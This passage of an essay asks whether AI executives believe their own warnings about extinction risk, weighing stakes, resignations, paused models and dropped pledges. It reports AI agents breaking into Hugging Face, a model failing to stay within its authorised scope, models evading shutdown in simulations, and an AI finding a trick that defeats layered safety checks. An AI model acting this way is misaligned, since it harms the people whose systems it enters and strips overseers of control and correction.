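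Critics sometimes attribute to Amodei the stronger view that only he can build AI safely. He called that an "outrageous lie", and Anthropic says he has never claimed it. He also has a motive unrelated to his shares. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent within three or four years. Amodei says this taught him how urgent it is to solve such problems, which he thinks only AI can tackle. That makes greed a less likely explanation for his views, but grief can also influence what people believe.

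### What people gave up

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Alexander says Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars in equity.

This kind of sacrifice is smaller for a believer than for a liar, for the same reason that the religious group did not want money payable after 21 May. Suppose Coxon's shares were worth $4 million and he saw a 30 per cent chance that nobody would be alive to spend the money. The shares would then be worth $2.8 million to him, which is still a great deal to give up. His forecast alone doesn't explain his leaving, so he presumably also thought the work was wrong. He gained public attention, which may be valuable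 to him, but it is an unreliable substitute for that much money. Kokotajlo took a similar risk in 2024 when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, which could have cost him $2 million in equity.

Anthropic also benefited from Coxon's departure. ABC News reports that the labs saw his post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders. According to Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026), Amodei pointed out in interviews that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible of the big companies.

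Coxon's resignation is good evidence of his own beliefs but weaker evidence of the executives' beliefs, since most of them stayed. El Destape reports that he claims to have heard executives and researchers express fear in private, which would mean that their private and public views agree. An employee at one of the labs told Obsolete much the same about a year before its article, saying that they had discussed the concern in very private settings and that it was usually genuine. Coxon wanted people to take the danger seriously, and the employee is anonymous. Still, Coxon had just left in protest and had no reason to protect his former bosses from a charge of lying.

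OpenAI's costly acts came after its own systems had caused harm. Axios reported in August 2026 (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*) that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A wider pause followed in September. Reuters then reported (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

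OpenAI's pause gave rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, and shelving a new flagship model meant giving up sales just as the company was falling short of its revenue targets. Nobody outside the company can quantify either loss. Anthropic and Google obviously benefited, since they could keep selling. The pause also helped OpenAI, because a spokesperson could cite it when the Associated Press asked what the labs stood to gain from their warnings.

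These actions don't reveal much about whether OpenAI's managers fear extinction. An executive who thought talk of extinction was nonsense would still stop training a system that hacked other companies, to avoid lawsuits, and wouldn't want to sell an agent that ignores its instructions. The pauses do show that OpenAI takes loss of control over its present systems seriously enough to accept losses over it.

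Withholding a model doesn't always mean the danger is real. In 2019 OpenAI said GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release. It later released the model, and Olson writes that the only effect was that people became more curious about the company. Amodei still worked at OpenAI then, and Alexander describes him in those years as anxious to the point of paranoia and constantly insisting that the work was too dangerous to release. If so, his misreporting gap was near zero and his belief gap was large.

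### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Daily Sabah describes a document with two columns, one for what Anthropic will avoid unilaterally and one for what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't commit to avoiding alone.

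A promise to pause requires no sacrifice until it has to be kept. By withdrawing its pledge, Anthropic gave up some credibility but protected itself from having to leave the market while others stayed. This helped its investors and hurt anyone who had joined or supported the company because of the pledge. The proposals that came later would not require the company to stop alone either. Umoh (2026) notes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed in September depend on the whole industry coordinating. Amodei told CBS that his call to slow down did not mean Anthropic would stop releasing more advanced models.

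Some readers conclude that he can't believe his own warnings. He could answer that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but even a small reduction in risk matters to someone who takes the danger seriously. Suppose he thinks that the chance of extinction is 10 per cent if Anthropic carries on and 9.8 per cent if it stops alone. With eight billion people alive, that difference amounts to 16 million expected deaths. To carry on with a clear conscience, he has to believe that Anthropic's absence would make things no safer, or that its work brings benefits large enough to outweigh the risk.

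Amodei does argue along those lines, saying that a ban would sacrifice medical cures and that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway. The second argument is stronger against a ban in one country than against a pause by one company, because if one company paused, other American labs would still be competing with China. Dropping the pledge is therefore consistent with a sincere fear of AI, but the case for dropping it depends on the belief that Anthropic's presence does more good than harm, which is the belief its stake is most likely to have shaped.

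### Reassurance from people who sell chips and models

People who say that AI is safe have stakes too. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose market value grew from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. In a 2023 *New Yorker* profile, which Obsolete quotes, he said of AI, "I know how it works, so there's nothing there," compared it to a microwave oven, and claimed never to have worried about it. According to the same profile, he told another audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, a precaution that seems inconsistent with comparing AI to a microwave.

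He may just have been brushing off a journalist over breakfast, so that contrast is weak evidence of lying. The larger problem is that his reassurance is weak evidence of what he believes. If 90 per cent of unworried chip makers would say they weren't worried, and 60 per cent of worried ones would say the same because alarm is bad for sales, then hearing it raises the chance that he is unworried from 50 per cent to 60 per cent (0.9/1.5). His reason isn't persuasive either. Knowing how chips process data isn't enough to predict what a trained model will do, just as knowing how neurons fire isn't enough to predict what a person will do.

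Nvidia's charge of regulatory capture deserves the same skepticism, because Anthropic supports controls on exports of advanced chips, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. Each company is accusing the other of backing policies that serve its own business, and both may be right.

LeCun's lack of worry about extinction, like Amodei's concern, is at least a decade old. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to stop talking about the danger, and brought LeCun and other Facebook researchers to help. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, as Obsolete recounts it, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world by rushing into AI. LeCun's view of extinction, unlike his doubts about language models, suited his employer from the start, so the timing check gives no evidence that he believes it. He probably does anyway, since scientists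 have long disagreed about the risk.

Some other leaders' reassurances may be less sincere. Obsolete, citing several independent sources, reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill everyone and has privately dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI, while its chief technology officer signed a public letter about the risk of extinction. The two men may simply disagree.

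### "For too long the industry lied"

Amodei has himself accused those who play down AI's risks of dishonesty, telling CBS News in September 2026 that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). According to Infobae, he said that much of the industry had wanted to present the technology as positively as possible, but that Anthropic had never done so.

The published accounts of the interview give no names and no evidence that the speakers believed something other than what they said. The Page story would support him if it is true. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said publicly by 2024 that AI could lead to human extinction, so at least the leading labs had not hidden that risk. The remark also flatters him, because it presents Anthropic as the honest company six weeks before it published its prospectus.

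His emphasis has shifted. His long 2024 essay on AI's benefits was partly a response to his reputation as a doomer. In July 2025 he said it made him very angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. Just over a year later he told CBS, "We need to slow down." He explained, plausibly, that he had talked about exponential progress since before he founded Anthropic but hadn't fully appreciated how it would feel when it came. He was admitting that his earlier belief was wrong, and the error suited a growing company.

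He also offers reassurance. In 2025 he called some doomers' arguments that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense". A company that develops frontier AI needs safe AI to be possible more than it needs any of his other claims to be true, so listeners should treat this reassurance as cautiously as Huang's microwave remark.

In the CBS interview, Amodei compared safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but five layers have them in different places, so very little gets through all five. If each layer independently stopped nine in ten dangerous acts, only one in 100,000 would get past all of them (0.1⁵). But if the AI finds a trick that defeats every layer in one case in 100, at least one in 100 gets through, a thousand times more. An AI that searches for weaknesses is the kind most likely to find such a trick. Amodei said in the same interview that a powerful enough model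 can evade attempts to shut it down, and that researchers have seen this in simulations.

### Three claims in one warning

When an AI leader warns about the technology he is building, he usually makes three claims together. The checks support them to different degrees.

| Claim | Do those who make it believe it? | What may have shaped the belief | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is real | Probably. Altman said so before OpenAI existed, and Coxon gave up money over it. | Selection, since people who worry about AI are drawn to safety work. Reassurers such as Huang have the opposite stake. | Fairly far, because many researchers outside the companies agree that the risk is not negligible. |
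| The risk is near | Coxon probably does. For the chief executives, the evidence is no better than for their AGI dates. | A near danger implies a powerful product, which attracts investors, and adds urgency to calls for regulation. | Less far. The survey result that Alexander cites has no date, so it doesn't support this claim. |
| We should build it anyway | Probably. Founders have staked their careers on it. | Nearly everything: the belief became useful when they started their companies, and no outcome can refute it. | Least far. Listeners should ask people who neither work for the labs nor compete with them. |
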